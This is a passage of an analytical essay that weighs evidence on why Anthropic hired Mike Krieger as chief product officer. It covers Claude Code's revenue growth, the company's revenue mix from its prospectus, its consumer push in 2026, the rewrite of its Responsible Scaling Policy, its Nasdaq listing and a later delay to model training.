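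Claude Code, the company's programming agent, was probably the main cause of the growth. An interviewee in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called it "the biggest catalyst". Anthropic has said that it went from a research preview to "a billion-dollar product in six months". The billion is an annual rate, roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so monthly sales were about $83 million. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* suggests that the six months ran from the public launch in mid-2025, not from the preview that February. By February 2026 the annual rate had passed $2.5 billion.

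How much credit Krieger deserves for this is unclear. Boris Cherny built Claude Code in the company's experimental group, and it did not come from a consumer plan. Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* credits the group's method of trying things at the edge of what Claude can do, testing rough versions on early users, and scaling up whatever works. The models also mattered. Kahn reports that Claude had until recently led almost all the public tests of coding ability, and a weaker model in the same product would have sold worse.

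Krieger was in charge of products while Claude Code went from a prototype to something large companies could buy, which required the billing, support and security that such customers expect. He probably deserves more credit for that work than for the idea. Settling the question would take a record of who decided to give Claude Code staff and computing power.

The timing of Anthropic's growth doesn't settle the question either. Hobart (2026) says in *Understanding Anthropic* that Claude Code "got big at the end of 2025", and puts the company's revenue growth at 48% in the last quarter of 2025, 132% in the first quarter of 2026 and 144% in the second. About 87% of the revenue Anthropic had reported by the end of September 2026 came in that year, and Krieger was CPO for at most the first few days of it. But customers were paying largely for products that Anthropic had begun while he was CPO.

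### Krieger's move to Labs

In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Krieger would step down as CPO to work in Anthropic Labs with co-founder Ben Mann. Ami Vora, who had joined at the end of 2025, took over the product organisation. Daniela Amodei said that the speed of AI progress "demands a different approach to how we build". She wanted one group to discover experimental products and another to scale them for business customers and a growing number of users.

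Krieger gave a more personal reason four months later. He said to Alex Heath of Sources that in autumn 2025 he had told Daniela Amodei he wanted to leave and start a company. The product organisation had grown to several hundred people, and he had drifted out of what his coach calls his "zone of competence". He stayed to run a new version of Labs, which works in two-week sprints and employs mostly former founders.

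Both accounts can be true, since a company may reorganise for good reasons and also to keep someone it values. Krieger had managed a large engineering team at Instagram, so the size of the department can't have been new to him. More likely, he preferred building to managing. After Artifact he had looked for a job close to a founder's, and by late 2025 the CPO post no longer fit that description.

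Anthropic kept developing products to sell after Krieger left the post. It filled the job at once, and Krieger says the mission of Labs is to "find the next Claude Code". One Labs product is Claude Design, which makes mockups from written instructions. After Anthropic launched it, Krieger abruptly left the board of Figma, a design software company, and Figma's shares fell, evidently because investors took the threat seriously. He said that Claude Design had a different use from Figma's tools and that it "would be a tragedy" for Anthropic to have the only product in any field. This further supports the product claim, but Vora ran the main product department from January 2026 onwards, so its work from then on is at most indirect evidence about Krieger's hire.

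### Who pays for Claude

The consumer claim depends heavily on how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from individuals, which the company has never published. Kahn's profile gives no percentage. It reports more than 300,000 business customers and, from news accounts, tens of millions of individual users, most of whom Anthropic says use Claude for work. It also reports that in summer 2025 Anthropic gave investors a figure of $3.1 billion in revenue from its API, the interface companies use to build Claude into their own software, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI's. The $3.1 billion must be an annual rate or a forecast, because Anthropic's total revenue for the first half of 2025 was under $1.2 billion.

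In the prospectus, Anthropic divided its revenue by how customers pay. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based sales, where the bill depends on how much a customer uses Claude, and 20% came from subscriptions. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site about why Anthropic seems indifferent to ordinary users, gives the amounts as $13.1 billion from usage and $3.2 billion from subscriptions. In 2025, usage supplied 83% of revenue and subscriptions 17%.

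Subscriptions include the Team and Enterprise plans for businesses as well as Claude Pro and Claude Max for individuals, so individual plans brought in less than a fifth of revenue. Individuals may have spent more than that in total, since a programmer working alone can also pay by usage. Sacra, a research firm, reports that customers spending at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue in the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining 26%. Hardly any individual spends $100,000 a year on Claude, so individuals accounted for about a quarter of revenue at most, and probably much less, because the smaller customers include many businesses.

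Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* states that 80% of Anthropic's business comes from enterprise customers. This is plausible, but the 80% figure in the prospectus does not confirm it, because that figure describes how customers pay rather than who they are.

Anthropic's other choices in the prospectus also suggest a focus on business customers. The company did not say how many daily users, monthly users or paying subscribers it had. It reported that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, but left out Pro and Max subscribers because, it said, a fixed price can't show whether spending rises or falls. It also said it organises its research priorities, product plans and sales teams around business uses.

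When Krieger joined, a Claude Pro subscriber paid $20 a month. In the third quarter of 2026, companies with Claude Enterprise spent less than $75 a month on average for each employee who didn't use Claude Code. For the heaviest 5% of Claude Code users, they spent about twenty times as much, up to $1,500 a month each.

Individuals still matter to Anthropic, partly because they bring Claude to work. A programmer who likes it at home may persuade an employer to buy it, so Anthropic needs fewer salespeople. The company therefore counts the computing cost of free users as a sales and marketing expense, and it warned investors that a rival with a stronger consumer business could draw these users away. Anthropic can thus have good reason to court consumers without trying to beat ChatGPT in that market. This describes the company in 2026, and it fits what Krieger said about consumers in 2025, but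 it is weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted from him in May 2024.

### The consumer work of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic ran two advertisements during the Super Bowl, the most expensive television slot in the United States. In the campaign, AI assistants interrupted conversations to promote made-up products, and Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising. OpenAI had introduced advertisements to the free version of ChatGPT.

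Later that month Anthropic hired Adam Feldman to lead consumer product, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic hires consumer product lead and signals serious push into consumer AI* (2026). Feldman's stated aim was AI that millions of people would use every day. The digest treats the hire as an "explicit pivot" towards consumers, and argues that a pivot was inevitable because people start using at work the products they use at home, as they did with Gmail. The digest is a second-hand summary of a talk show. The appointment is probably real, but calling it a pivot is the commentators' interpretation.

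Bloomberg is a better source, because Krieger spoke to it in May 2026. He said that since late 2025 Anthropic had assigned employees to improve how Claude handled questions about health, travel and recipes. They were also working on the chatbot's "quality, polish and performance", including how quickly a person could ask a question after opening the mobile app. Bloomberg wrote that Anthropic "originally aimed" Claude at businesses and that it had recently made inroads with consumers.

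Krieger had consumer ideas of his own by then. He told Heath that health was the area where Anthropic should do more for the public, and that its Opus 4.7 model had made analyzing genetic and laboratory data "actually useful versus cute". He thought outside companies that connect their services to Claude might also produce consumer successes.

Claude's consumer audience was still small. Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini. Its analyst Nate Elliott, quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". Anthropic had also passed up advertising, a common way to pay for a free mass-market service. Dario Amodei told Kahn that selling users' attention to advertisers gives companies a reason to make their products addictive,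 and Rijo found no advertising business in the prospectus. Without ads, free users of Claude bring in money only if they subscribe or help to win a business customer.

By 2026 Anthropic did want more consumers, so a weak form of the consumer claim is true of the company. But the dates suggest that this wasn't why it hired Krieger. If Anthropic had recruited him to win over the public, it probably wouldn't have waited about eighteen months to assign people to work on recipes and travel. That work began in his last months as CPO, and the advertisements and Feldman's appointment came after he had left the post.

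### The Responsible Scaling Policy and the pressure to grow

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. In the exchange that Mowshowitz published, Nathan Calvin said the third version abandons the company's promise to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, regardless of what its rivals did. Calvin also criticised Anthropic for adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on the models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

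Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, was harsher. She said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests, and called the new policy "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Her criticism of the company doesn't involve Krieger. It also doesn't fit a turn that began in 2024, because she thinks Anthropic's safety policies were inadequate from the start. In her view, they focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing chatbots, such as ordinary errors.

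The rewrite is still the best evidence for the safety claim, since Anthropic loosened a rule that could have forced it to stop. But the evidence doesn't include a particular model that the old rule would have held back. Amodei's defence is also hard to test, because if his "race to the top" works best from the frontier, almost anything that keeps Anthropic there can count as a safety measure. A critic can reasonably reply that a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive.

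Stopping had become very expensive for Anthropic. The company took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. According to the amended filing of 2 November, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, while much of its revenue came from customers without long-term contracts. Delaying a new model would not cost Anthropic all its sales, but it has to keep growing to meet those payments.

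Krieger himself drew the closest link between his products and the race that worries safety critics. He told Kahn that Anthropic would make a version of Claude for a particular profession only if doing so helped solve a hard problem in general intelligence, or created "a flywheel effect" that sped up progress towards superhuman AI. Claude Code met the second test, because it might write the code for future models. His willingness to back a product because it would speed up AI progress is hard to reconcile with his remark in 2024 that he had five years of product work to do with existing models.

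The flywheel later became central to the company's plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. In the amended filing, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. This connects Krieger's products to the race, but it doesn't show that he put sales ahead of safety, since people at Anthropic also hoped that AI would speed up safety research.

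### The listing and the November delays

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT. The company had raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the shares opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, and briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. They closed the day at $97.

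Outside shareholders have limited power over Anthropic. The company gave its founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The founders can therefore accept a lower profit for the sake of safety, but the same arrangement makes it hard for anyone outside to insist that they do.

Eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into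 making AI more capable.

Few readers of the prospectus would have expected this. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic then slowed down alone, after dropping its formal promise to do so. That is evidence against the safety claim, though a voluntary delay is easier to cut short than one the rules require.

The delay may do little to reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. That may be partly because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. But the estimate covers only the training delay and measures its benefit to the world, while the safety claim is about what Anthropic was willing to give up. The pause in releases is better evidence of that, because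 it holds back models the company could otherwise sell. Its cost will depend on how long the filters take and what OpenAI and Google release in the meantime. Krieger left the CPO post ten months before Amodei announced these steps, so they are evidence about the company and not about his hiring.
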